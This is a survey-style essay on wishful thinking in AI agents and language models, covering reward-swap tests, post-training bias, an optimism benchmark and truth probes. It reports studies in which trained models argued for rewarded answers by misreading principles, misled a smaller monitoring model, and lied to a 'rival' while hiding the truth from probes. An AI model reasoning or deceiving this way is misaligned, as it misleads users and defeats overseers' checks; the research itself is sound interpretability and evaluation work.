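The gamble needs a small change to make this fair. With odds of one in ten, an agent paid for the more likely outcome should almost always play, so it gains little by tracking the draw. Suppose instead that a machine draws a red or a white ball with equal probability. A light flashes for 80% of red balls and 20% of white ones, so the chance of red is 0.8 after a flash and 0.2 without one. One agent gets 4 if it plays and the ball is red, and the other gets 4 if it plays and the ball is white. Both can take a safe payment of 2 instead, so each should play when its colour is more likely than not.

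| Agent's forecast of red | After a flash, red pays | After a flash, white pays | No flash, red pays | No flash, white pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always overestimates red by 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Caplin and Leahy's model, cost weight 4 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

All the agents in the table make the right choice every time and earn 2.6 per play on average, so training on reward would not correct any of them. Only the wishful pair disagree with each other about red. The agent that always overestimates red has a false belief, but its reward did not cause that belief.

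No published study appears to have run this test. One obstacle is that researchers usually read a network's beliefs by fitting a probe to the true probabilities, which can hide a bias. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, but the wishful agent rewarded for red has stored them as 0.92 and 0.40. A linear probe can convert the stored values to the true ones, making the agent's beliefs look accurate. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) has the same problem. Its agents learned to report where they thought objects were through an output that did not influence their actions. Training pushed those reports towards the truth, so accurate reports would not prove that the agents' choices rest on accurate beliefs.

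The solution is to fit the probe where neither colour is rewarded and then leave it unchanged. This could be done with a goal-conditioned agent if one of its goals had nothing to do with the ball. Another option is to start as Li and colleagues did, by training one network to predict the draws and fitting the probe, and then to train two copies on opposite rewards. Reward training might shift the network's activity for reasons unrelated to belief and so change the probe's output. A second machine whose draws never affect either agent's reward would reveal this, since the two agents' forecasts for it should still agree.

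Experimenters would also need to know how large a difference to expect by chance, which they could estimate by training several agents on the same reward from different starting weights. To confirm that the test can detect wishful thinking, they could build a wishful agent on purpose. *Limited or Biased* (2022) describes how to do this for simulated investors by fitting a model of the market to data from random trading, raising the probability of good outcomes in that model and training an agent inside it. If the test failed to detect wishful thinking in such an agent, a negative result for other agents would be little evidence that they were free of it.

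Finally, researchers should check that the forecast influences the choice. For example, when there was no flash, they could replace the agent's internal state with its state after a flash. If the probe's reading changes but the agent's choice does not, the probe has detected a forecast that the agent doesn't use.

Training might also favour a lean towards reward because it leads to better choices. Suppose an agent learns the odds of the original gamble from repeated plays, moving its estimate a fifth of the way towards each win but only a tenth of the way towards each loss. Its estimate of red settles at around 0.18 instead of 0.10. If white paid instead, its estimate of red would settle at around 0.05, and the test would detect the difference. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) reports that language models learn in this lopsided way about options they have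 chosen, and its simulations with reinforcement-learning agents suggest that this is rational in the tasks it studied. The forecast would still be wishful, since it depends on which colour pays.

### What existing experiments can stand in for

Some published experiments need only small changes to become versions of the test. In the odour task, Hennig and colleagues could replace the reward with an equally large penalty that arrives at the same times. A wishful network would overestimate the chance of a coming reward in the original task and underestimate the chance of a coming penalty in the modified one. The bias might be small, because these networks learn from errors in predicted reward, and that training corrects values that are too high as well as those that are too low. A network trained only on whether its choices lead to reward gets no such correction.

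Another of their tasks would not work for a test that swaps the rewards. Its trials come in blocks of five, with rewards of either 1 or 10, and the network has to infer which kind of block it is in. The blocks differ only in the size of the reward, so swapping the rewards would just swap the names of the blocks.

So far, studies of trained agents show only that networks trained on reward can develop belief-like states that track what matters to the reward, and that the Sokoban agent uses its forecasts to act. The studies that compare decoded beliefs with ideal ones leave much of the variation unexplained (33% in the odour task). Some of that could be noise or information the network never needed, and some could be a bias towards reward. Fitting a readout to the ideal beliefs can't distinguish these possibilities, because it removes any bias that a linear correction can undo.

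## Language models and the outcomes they are trained to favour

Researchers can ask a language model for a forecast in words, without fitting a probe. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, does not reward it for favouring good news. Developers then train it further, often on scores that people or other models give its answers. This stage, called post-training, could bias the model's beliefs even without conditioning on success or tuning a world model for reward. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and rewarding the answer also trains the reasoning.

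### How a reward for an answer trains the reasoning

The model writes its reasoning first and its answer last, and the score often depends only on the answer. Training then makes every word of a high-scoring text more likely. In reinforcement-learning terms, each word is an action, including the words in which the model estimates a probability.

Suppose a model advises people on the gamble. In 90% of its texts it writes that a win is unlikely, and it recommends the risky action in 5% of those. In the other 10% it writes that a win is likely, and it recommends the risky action in 80% of those. If the scorer rewards every recommendation of the risky action, the rewarded texts that call a win unlikely make up 4.5% of all texts (0.9 × 0.05), and those that call it likely make up 8% (0.1 × 0.8). A model that learns to imitate the rewarded texts will therefore write that a win is likely 64% of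 the time instead of 10%, although it has learned nothing new about the machine.

The result is different if the reward is the money that the machine pays. A text with the gloomy forecast earns 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.97 on average, and a text with the hopeful forecast earns 0.52. Weighting the texts by their earnings lowers the share of hopeful forecasts from 10% to about 6%. A reward that depends on what happens in the world discourages false forecasts that lead to worse choices, but a reward for a particular answer strengthens any reasoning that leads to that answer.

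### Three accounts from human psychology

Writers on human reasoning have proposed mechanisms much like this one. Phil Goetz's *Backchaining causes wishful thinking* starts from the way animals plan, working backwards from a goal. To eat termites, an animal needs a stick covered in termites, and for that it needs the right sort of stick and a termite mound. At each step it has to find one thing that makes the next step possible. It doesn't have to list everything that could go wrong, because actions are fairly reliable and an empty stick is easy to notice.

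Goetz argues that believing is also an action, and that human minds probably build chains of inference with the same old machinery they use for planning. The mind starts from a conclusion that would feel good, finds a belief that would support it, and then finds another that would support that belief. It doesn't look for anything that would refute these beliefs, and people seldom find out quickly that a belief is false. The mind also accepts long chains in which each step is only a little more likely than not, even though five independent steps with a probability of 0.6 each have a joint probability of only 0.08.

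Goetz adds that a planner working forwards, from what it knows to what follows, would avoid the bias but have far too many possibilities to search. However, searching backwards is harmless if the agent then looks just as hard for reasons against the conclusion. The bias comes from stopping as soon as each step has some support.

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explains the bias as a result of learning instead of search. If a trip to lion country ends in a mauling, the brain should become less likely to plan such trips. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, and a visual system that learned from reward in the same way would learn not to see lions. Vision can't work like that, but Alexander suggests that reinforcement partly shapes some of our reasoning, as if thoughts were actions. For example, a thought about overdue taxes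 is unpleasant, so the person has it less often and the taxes stay unpaid.

In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander published a reader's objection that the brain learns a map of how good each situation is and then moves toward the better ones. A lion has a very low value on this map, and an agent avoids it better if that value is accurate. Learning that something is bad does not punish the thinking that discovered it. Likewise, an agent that lowers its value for the risky action to 0.4 has made a useful correction.

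Byrnes (2023) points out in *Valence & Beliefs* that nobody spends all day opening their wallet expecting to find it full of cash. He concludes that the brain is well protected against wishful thinking, and he attributes this to model-based reinforcement learning, which keeps the world model separate from desires. Desires can still influence beliefs because they control attention and movement. For example, a person can leave a bank statement unopened or keep thinking about the one encouraging sign.

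The three accounts lead to different predictions about an agent that has to attend to all the evidence. On Byrnes's account, most of the bias should disappear. On Goetz's account, it should remain, because the agent still searches only for supporting evidence. On Alexander's account, it should depend on which thoughts were rewarded in the past, and it should continue after the reward stops.

Alexander's account describes the post-training of a language model almost literally, since the same update changes both the model's written reasoning and its answer. The protection that Byrnes describes is weaker in language models, because pretraining corrects the network using its prediction errors, but post-training then adjusts the same network for reward.

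### Arguing for the rewarded answer

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained language models to favour certain answers, instructed them to do the opposite, and examined the reasoning the models wrote. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta.

The researchers drew their prompts from three collections. The first had 300 harmful requests. The second had 288 choices between a safe option with a middling result and a risky option that might turn out better or worse. The risky option was better on average in only some of these choices. The third had 299 choices between a reward now and a larger reward later. The researchers trained one model to comply with the harmful requests and four others to each recommend one of the safe, risky, immediate or delayed options. They kept about a fifth of the prompts for testing.

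In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, with its reasoning and its answer in separately marked parts. In the four choice settings, a response scored 1 if it recommended the favoured option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated how fully the response complied. The training algorithm then used the highest-scoring responses to each prompt, including their reasoning, as examples of what to write, and the lowest-scoring ones as examples of what to avoid. The average score usually reached its maximum within the ten rounds.

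At test time the prompt also contained a list of principles that opposed the training, such as choosing whatever brings the greatest long-term benefit. All five models followed these principles less often as training continued, and they increasingly justified the rewarded answer by misreading or downplaying them. One model that had learned to prefer immediate payoffs wrote that it might not even need the delayed reward in a year. Another concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

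A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these ratings, one of the two researchers rated 50 of the same texts. The scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. Howe and Carroll also found that such arguments could mislead a small model they used to check for violations. They ran each experiment once, on a single kind of model, and report no error bars.

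The experiment with the four models trained on choices comes close to the reward-swap test. Two copies of one network learned from the same choices with opposite rewards, and each came to argue for the side its reward favoured, so the reward must have determined which side it argued for. But the researchers compared only recommendations and arguments and did not ask for forecasts, so a model could have estimated the odds of the risky option correctly and recommended it anyway. Asking both copies how likely the risky option was to pay off would show whether their beliefs had also diverged.

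Training therefore biased the model's answers and, if the ratings are reliable, its arguments. Nobody measured whether it also biased the model's beliefs. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could faithfully write down reasoning that leans towards a conclusion, or it could settle on the answer first and add the reasoning afterwards. Their judge saw only the text, which can look the same in both cases. One way to tell these cases apart would be to replace the slanted argument with a fair one halfway through and see whether the answer changes.

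In the main version of the experiment, the instructions told the four choice models to give the answer they believed to be correct before working through the principles. The models therefore stated their conclusion before arguing for it, which is Goetz's backward order. Howe and Carroll reply that a model writes everything in one go, so when it states its view it already has the information that it must reconcile that view with the principles. They also tried a stricter version that simply told the models to follow the principles. The models complied more often on average, but in most settings their compliance still fell during training.

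In this experiment, training rewarded the model for recommending a gamble regardless of the result, and someone else would win or lose the money. The model therefore "wants" to give a certain answer, in the sense that an agent wants what its training makes it choose. It has no stake in whether the gamble wins, so an inflated estimate of the chance of winning would be useful to it only as an argument for the recommendation.

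### Motives that work on people

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tried to create a motive in language models with words alone. They repeated four studies of political opinion on ten models from five companies. The original studies were published between 2013 and 2016 and had 8,558 participants in total.

In one study, people gave their opinion of a 2007 US energy law. They moved towards their party's position if they expected to have to justify their party affiliation, but not if they expected to have to justify their opinion. In another study, politicised accounts of the science lowered support for fracking and carbon nanotubes. In the remaining two, people judged the strength of arguments for and against a policy, under conditions that varied in such things as the parties' positions and how sharply the parties disagreed.

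The models' opinions did not change from condition to condition the way people's did. Pate and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Models gave enough answers for 22 comparisons of opinions, and only three showed a statistically significant match, with values of 0.53, 0.42 and 0.31. No model had a significant match in more than one study. Follow-up tests that asked some of the models for reasons or gave them a demographic profile did not produce the human pattern either.

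Models tended to support a policy more when they rated the arguments for it as stronger than those against, although every model did this less consistently than people. In one of the two studies with arguments, six of the seven models gave ratings that matched people's moderately well, but none did in the other study.

The cues also affected whether a model answered. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers in all four studies. On the energy law, Claude 3 Haiku often failed to answer when prompted to justify a party affiliation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often failed to answer when given no motive.

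This result is weak evidence about outcomes that training has taught a model to favour. A request to defend one's party can influence a person who has a party, but the models had none. Pate and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did show motivated reasoning when the prompt gave them a persona; in that case, the favoured conclusion belongs to the character the model is playing. They also use "base" misleadingly, to mean models without a persona rather than models straight from pretraining, so the study can't show what post-training contributes.

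The study also did not measure beliefs about what will happen. The models rated their support for a policy and the strength of arguments, and a person can change their support for a law without changing their predictions about its effects.

### A benchmark for optimism

Asking models for probabilities is more direct. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using decisions that a manager might face. Optimism ranked near the bottom by average strength. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested only for optimism and reached a much stronger conclusion, that fourteen of sixteen models are optimistic.

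They wrote 60 short scenarios about study, business, health, public policy, work projects and everyday life. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but finds some topics less familiar than others. The model estimates the probability that the student passes and, in a separate query, the probability that the student does not. With S for the estimate of success and F for the estimate of failure, both in per cent, the score is

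Skew = S − (100 − F).

A coherent forecaster scores 0. In the exam scenario, GPT-5.4 gave 72 for passing and 20 for failing, so its score was 72 − (100 − 20) = −8. Cho and Koshiyama count a positive average as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen models had positive averages, from +4.2 to +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −7.7. The average was 0 on 15 control questions that stated the odds or let the model calculate them, so the effect arises only when a model has to estimate a probability itself.

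### What the score can and cannot detect

Without the brackets, the formula is S + F − 100, which stays the same if we swap S and F. A model that gives success a 70% chance and failure a 45% chance scores +15, and so does one that gives success 45% and failure 70%, although the second rates failure as more likely.

A model's answers can be wrong in two ways, and a little algebra shows which of them the score picks up. Let p be the true chance of success in per cent. Say that the model adds a points to any event that the question names, and that it also leans towards good outcomes by b points, raising success and lowering failure by the same amount. Then

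S = p + a + b and F = (100 − p) + a − b,

so Skew = 2a. The optimism b cancels, and only the tendency to overrate whatever the question names is left. Caplin and Leahy's wishful agent, which puts its chance of winning the gamble at 86% and its chance of losing at 14%, would score exactly 0.

Optimism can affect the score if it raises S by more or less than it lowers F. It can therefore produce a positive score without any tendency to overrate named events, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish these two causes.

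Cho and Koshiyama publish separate averages for six models, based on a smaller set of runs. Rounding can make their scores differ from the sums by 0.1.

| Model | Success (S) | Failure (F) | Skew | S − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
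| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Cho and Koshiyama define classical optimism as an average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure. None of the six models fits this definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 fit the opposite pattern, which they call pessimism, yet both are among the fourteen "optimistic" models. They say that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both estimates and is not optimistic in the usual sense, but they still count it among the fourteen.

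The last column is a better guide to optimism because the tendency a cancels out. It can't show whether a model is too optimistic, since the scenarios have no known outcomes and failure may really be more likely than success. But all the models saw the same scenarios, so they can be compared with each other. Gemini Flash 3 leans about 10 points further towards success than Gemini Pro 3.1, although their scores are almost equal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two supposed pessimists, leans towards failure less than two of the supposed optimists.

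Fourteen of the sixteen models gave an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to more than 100% on average. This inconsistency could matter to anyone who asks a model only about success or only about failure, but it isn't evidence of optimism. Ten of the models have no separate figures for success and failure, and of the five "optimistic" models in the table, only two rated success as more likely than failure, both by less than three points.

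Cho and Koshiyama tested for flattery by changing whether the scenario was about a stranger, the model itself or a friend, and the results changed by less than two points. This is some evidence against flattery, but the test doesn't address the tendency to overrate whatever the question names.

Cho and Koshiyama also applied the formula to other questions, in a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios. When models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and, separately, not acting, six of the seven had negative scores, down to about −70. Cho and Koshiyama interpret these scores as caution. But a cautious adviser would rate inaction highly, and a score of −70 means that the two ratings add up to only 30, so the model recommended neither option strongly. The formula fits even less well when models rate the importance of opportunities and of risks, because those two ratings need not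 add up to 100.

### Before and after post-training

In the benchmark's most useful experiment, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven pairs of models, each a pretrained model and the chat model its developer made from it by post-training. The two models in a pair share their architecture and pretraining, so a difference in their answers should come from post-training.

| Family | Pairs | Change in Skew from pretrained to chat model |
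|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score in every Qwen pair and raised it in every Llama pair, so it clearly changes the probabilities that models state. But the paper gives only the combined score for these pairs, and the change could lie entirely in how readily a model calls any named event likely. After post-training, the small Gemma model scored +36, which means it gave an event and its opposite an average of 68% each. That is hard to interpret as a hopeful view of the future. For the two largest Qwen models, the total probability given to an event and its opposite fell from 116% to 102% and 100%, so post-training made them more coherent. The smallest Qwen model's total fell from 88% to 79%, further below 100%.

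Among the pretrained models, two Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral model did so 11% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's training put more weight on helpfulness and Qwen's on truthfulness. This could explain a tendency to say yes too easily just as well as optimism.

This benchmark measures bias in a model's answers. If a model held one estimate for the exam and reported it both times, the two answers would add up to 100%. It may instead form a new estimate for each question, or distort a single estimate when it answers, and the benchmark can't distinguish these. The outcomes also affect other people, such as a student or a shop owner, and the instructions describe the model as an outside observer.

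A better test would adapt the reward swap to stories and change only whether the event is welcome. Two stories would include the same weather report, but heavy rain would fill an empty reservoir in the first and ruin a festival in the second. The model would estimate the chance of heavy rain in each. Any tendency to overrate the named event affects both answers equally, so a higher estimate in the first story would be a sign of wishful thinking. This would show whether a model leans towards what people in the story want, but not whether it leans towards outcomes it was trained to favour.

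## Reading beliefs from model internals when goals are mixed in

A model's stated forecast may differ from whatever it relies on when it acts, so an auditor may try to read the model's beliefs from its activations, usually with a truth probe. Such probes can work well on simple facts, but a probe that picks out true statements may also pick out statements that the model's training favours.

### How a truth probe works

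A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list at every layer. To build a truth probe, researchers feed the model many statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and record the list for the last word at one layer. They then choose a weight for each number so that

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

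is high for true statements and low for false ones. Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations, and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. The fitting procedure, logistic regression, picks the weights that make the labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model itself does not change. Researchers call the list of weights a truth direction, because moving the activations along it raises the score.

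Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why researchers might look for a model's beliefs in its internals. To find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q, we can offer them a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money, but researchers can read every number inside it, change any of them, and restart it with no memory of the last trial. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and explains its recommendations. It might base a recommendation on race but give some other reason, and reading its internal state could help expose this.

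Some researchers doubt that a system trained to predict the next word can have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the doubters confuse a system's training objective with how the system meets that objective. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many matters.

They propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, each to a greater or lesser degree, before we call it a belief:

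- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know.
- Coherence: they roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, stay the same when we rephrase a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state in choosing what to output.

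### Two hard cases

Two simple networks show what these conditions can detect. Both play the machine with red and white balls from the reward-swap test and get the prize of 4 when they play and the ball is red. One network is wishful. It stores the chance of red as 0.92 after the light flashes and 0.40 without a flash, when the true chances are 0.80 and 0.20. The other stores only the value of playing, which is 3.2 after a flash and 0.8 without one.

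The wishful network is fairly accurate. It rates red as more likely than white exactly when it should, and its average squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.16 for an ideal forecaster and 0.25 for always answering 0.5. But the network that stores only values does better, because a probe can learn to divide its numbers by 4, which gives exactly 0.80 and 0.20. A test of accuracy alone would therefore rank the network that has no belief about the ball above the wishful one.

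The two networks differ in coherence. The wishful network's chances of red and white add up to 1, and it could also store chances for combined events that are biased in the same way but still consistent. The other network has a number for playing but none for most statements about the draw, such as "this ball and the next are both red".

Checking uniformity also reveals when a probe is reading a stored value instead of a probability. If the prize rises to 8, the value after a flash becomes 6.4, and a probe that still divides by 4 gives a probability of 1.6. If white pays instead of red, the value after a flash is 0.8, and the probe puts the chance of red at 0.2 when it is 0.8. For the wishful network, the same probe reads the stored forecast correctly in every subject. However, an auditor usually judges a probe by how well its readings match the facts, and they will match less well on subjects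 where the network has something at stake. The auditor may then conclude that the probe has stopped working, when it has correctly decoded a biased belief.

Both networks pass the test of use, since both act on what they store.

| Condition | Wishful forecast | Action values only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mostly passes | passes while red pays 4 |
| Coherence | passes under any one goal | fails for most statements |
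| Uniformity | passes, though its errors vary with the stakes | fails when the prize changes |
| Use | passes | passes |

The conditions therefore detect a fused state but not wishful thinking. This isn't a flaw, because a wishful belief is still a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein use true beliefs as a baseline and suggest later extending the method to systematically false ones. The reward-swap test is one way to extend it to wishful thinking.

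### How probes have failed these conditions

Some probes have met one condition and failed others. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes only for accuracy, on statements without negations. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested probes of this kind on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

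*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that models represent truth in two dimensions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Coherence alone is also an unreliable criterion for identifying truth. Burns and colleagues (2022) searched for a direction whose readings for a statement and its negation were consistent, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a direction tracking whether most Westerners believe the statement would be just as consistent.

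A probe can also fail because the model has no consistent truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that not all language models have one, and that whether a model does depends on its capability. Even a direction that works across datasets may represent something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its own truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

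*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a check for selectivity. A probe should not classify a statement as true or false when it is neither, because a probe that does so has probably learned some property other than truth.

### When "true" and "wanted" carry the same label

A probe can't separate two properties that always occur together in its training data. Suppose one activation, x₁, is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another, x₂, is +3 for statements the model wants to be true and −3 for the rest. If the true statements in the training data are exactly the wanted ones, both activations predict the labels perfectly. The penalty on large weights then makes each weight proportional to the size of its activation, so w₂ is three times w₁. With w₁ = 1 and bias b = 0, a statement that is both true and wanted scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10.

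A true but unwanted statement scores 1 − 9 = −8, and a false but wanted one scores +8. The probe classifies all its training data correctly but misclassifies every statement for which truth and desire conflict. If the training data contained all four combinations of truth and desire equally often, x₂ would not help predict the label, and fitting would set its weight to 0.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this problem in real language models with a game. The prompt told the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model was supposed to report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. The main reward scheme gave 1 for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, with penalties for lying to an ally or telling a rival the truth. The rewarded answer was therefore always true for allies and always false for rivals.

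After this training, Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, lied to the rival on every test trial. Jayabahu fitted one truth probe on ally trials only and another on ally and rival trials, then tested both on new rival trials. AUROC here is the probability that a probe gives a random trial with a bit of 1 a higher score than a random trial with a bit of 0, so guessing gives 0.5. The ally probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs, and the mixed probe's was 1.000.

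The ally probe's score of 0.006 means that it ranks the trials almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the rewarded answer would. An auditor who had only this probe might wrongly conclude that the model had erased the truth.

The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so this result does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Fitting the mixed probe requires labelled examples of the model lying. Fitting on honest trials does not always lead to reversed readings. In two models that learned to give the rival the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

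Jayabahu found another problem with comparing conditions. Across 14 versions of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, probes refitted for each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe fitted on a reference version scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on honest trials. A researcher who refits the probe for each goal could therefore find a change in belief where there is none.

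The model's goal in this game is to give a certain answer, so its lies are not wishful thinking. The prompt also states the bit, and the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it. But the same remedy applies when the goal is a certain outcome, so the probe's training statements must include unwelcome truths and welcome falsehoods.

### Whether preference and truth share a direction

If models represented "good" and "true" along one direction, even careful labelling might not separate them. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models do something close to this.

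Researchers asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, whether it supported or opposed 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." From a roughly balanced subset of the answers, they extracted the direction along which the model's activations varied most. They then recorded activations while the model judged whether words were positive or negative, and whether claims about alphabetical order were right. They found a separate main direction for each task and compared readings along it with readings along the first direction. The correlations were 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the claims.

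They also pushed the activations along the first direction while the model reasoned about factual questions and the alphabetical order of words. Pushing towards the wrong answer caused the model to make more mistakes and often invent reasons for them, such as that "i" comes before "h". On the alphabetical task, the odds of a correct answer roughly doubled with each tenth of the way from a full push one way to no push. Pushing the activations affected reasoning in all eight chat models they tested.

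This shows that one intervention can change both approval and factual answers, which is worrying for truth probes, but it is weaker evidence that models confuse truth with goodness. Every task required a verdict, either "support" or "oppose", "positive" or "negative", "right" or "wrong". The researchers read the activations just before the model gave its verdict, so the shared direction could encode approval of whatever is in the question. In smaller models, the direction matched the model's own answers better than it matched the facts. Two quite different directions can also give highly correlated readings if both cleanly separate true claims from false ones. Lu, Song and Wang describe the direction as a signal of assent and expect it to have little influence on plain arithmetic.

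Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied models' choices rather than their verdicts. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to do, such as a maths problem or a piece of fiction. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, then fitted a linear probe on 4,000 of them to predict utility from activations. On unseen tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the fitting, the correlations for that topic were 0.83 and 0.87.

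In Gemma the direction also controls choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across 150 pairs, the model's probability of choosing the favoured task went from 0.01 at one extreme to 0.99 at the other, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. The same method did not produce this effect in Qwen, where the direction predicts choices but has not been shown to control them.

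They then ran the preference probe on 500 true and 500 false statements about facts that both models know. True statements scored higher on average, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, a random true statement outscores a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen. The probe therefore distinguishes true statements from false ones fairly well, even though it was fitted only to choices between tasks.

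However, the direction doesn't track truth alone. When a prompt told Gemma to play a compulsive liar, the gap reversed to −1.84, although the facts were the same and the model could still have known them. A simpler explanation is that a helpful assistant prefers to say true things and a liar prefers false ones. A separate program that encodes only the conversation's text, fitted to the same utilities, distinguished true from false statements about as well, and its readings also reversed under an instruction to lie. This part of the evidence can therefore be explained without a special connection between truth and preference inside the model.

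The result doesn't show whether there is also a separate truth direction. One could fit a truth probe and measure the angle between its weights and the preference direction, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites a study in which such angles only moderately predicted how well one truth probe worked on another's task, with a correlation of 0.59. The paper proposes a measure that accounts for how activations vary.

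A more direct test would use Gilg and colleagues' method for changing preferences. Telling a model "you adore cheese" raised the preference probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and the scores tracked the model's choices. The same instruction should not change a truth probe's reading of "this cheese contains goat's milk". If the reading rises whenever the model would like the statement to be true, either the probe is measuring preference or the model's beliefs are wishful.

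### One belief behind many answers

A belief should guide many different answers, so Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number per case could explain how a model responds to 16 differently worded requests. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and survey experiments with two possible results. There were 500 cases of each type. Some requests asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet on stated terms.

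Their statistical model assigns each case a degree of belief z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision it assumes that

ln(odds of yes) = α + β ln( z / (1 − z) ).

For each request, two fixed numbers, α and β, set the belief at which the model switches its decision and how sharply it switches. After fitting them, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the stated probabilities alone and used it to predict the decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the stated probabilities.

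For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula on two types of case and applied it to the third. Adding a second number per case did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable.

This is good evidence that capable models act as if they hold one degree of belief per question, at least in these settings, but it doesn't show that the belief is unbiased. Suppose a model states accurate probabilities but adds 1 to its log-odds whenever it decides whether to bet, as Caplin and Leahy's agent does with a prize of 4 and a cost weight of 4. It then accepts an even bet once its stated probability passes 0.27 instead of 0.5. The formula fits this model perfectly by setting α equal to β, so the bias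 looks like a preference for betting. If the model's stated probabilities are biased in the same direction, z will contain the bias and the fit won't reveal it.

### When actions depart from decoded beliefs

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a measure of how far an action departs from a decoded belief in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The gap is the expected value of the best action minus the expected value of the action the agent chose, both calculated under that belief. In the gamble, an agent that believes it has a 0.1 chance of winning and plays anyway has a gap of 0.6, because the best action has an expected value of 1 and playing has an expected value of 0.4.

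The result depends heavily on how the researcher decodes the belief. A wishful agent that puts its chance at 0.86 values the gamble at 3.4, so playing leaves no gap. But if the researcher has trained the probe to output the true chance of 0.1, the same choice produces a gap of 0.6. The agent then seems to ignore an accurate belief, although it is actually acting on a biased one.

Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a 9-by-9 grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate its position, whether it had the key and whether it had opened the door, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each state. For each of 3,194 decisions, they compared the move the model made without reasoning to the one it made after writing out its reasoning.

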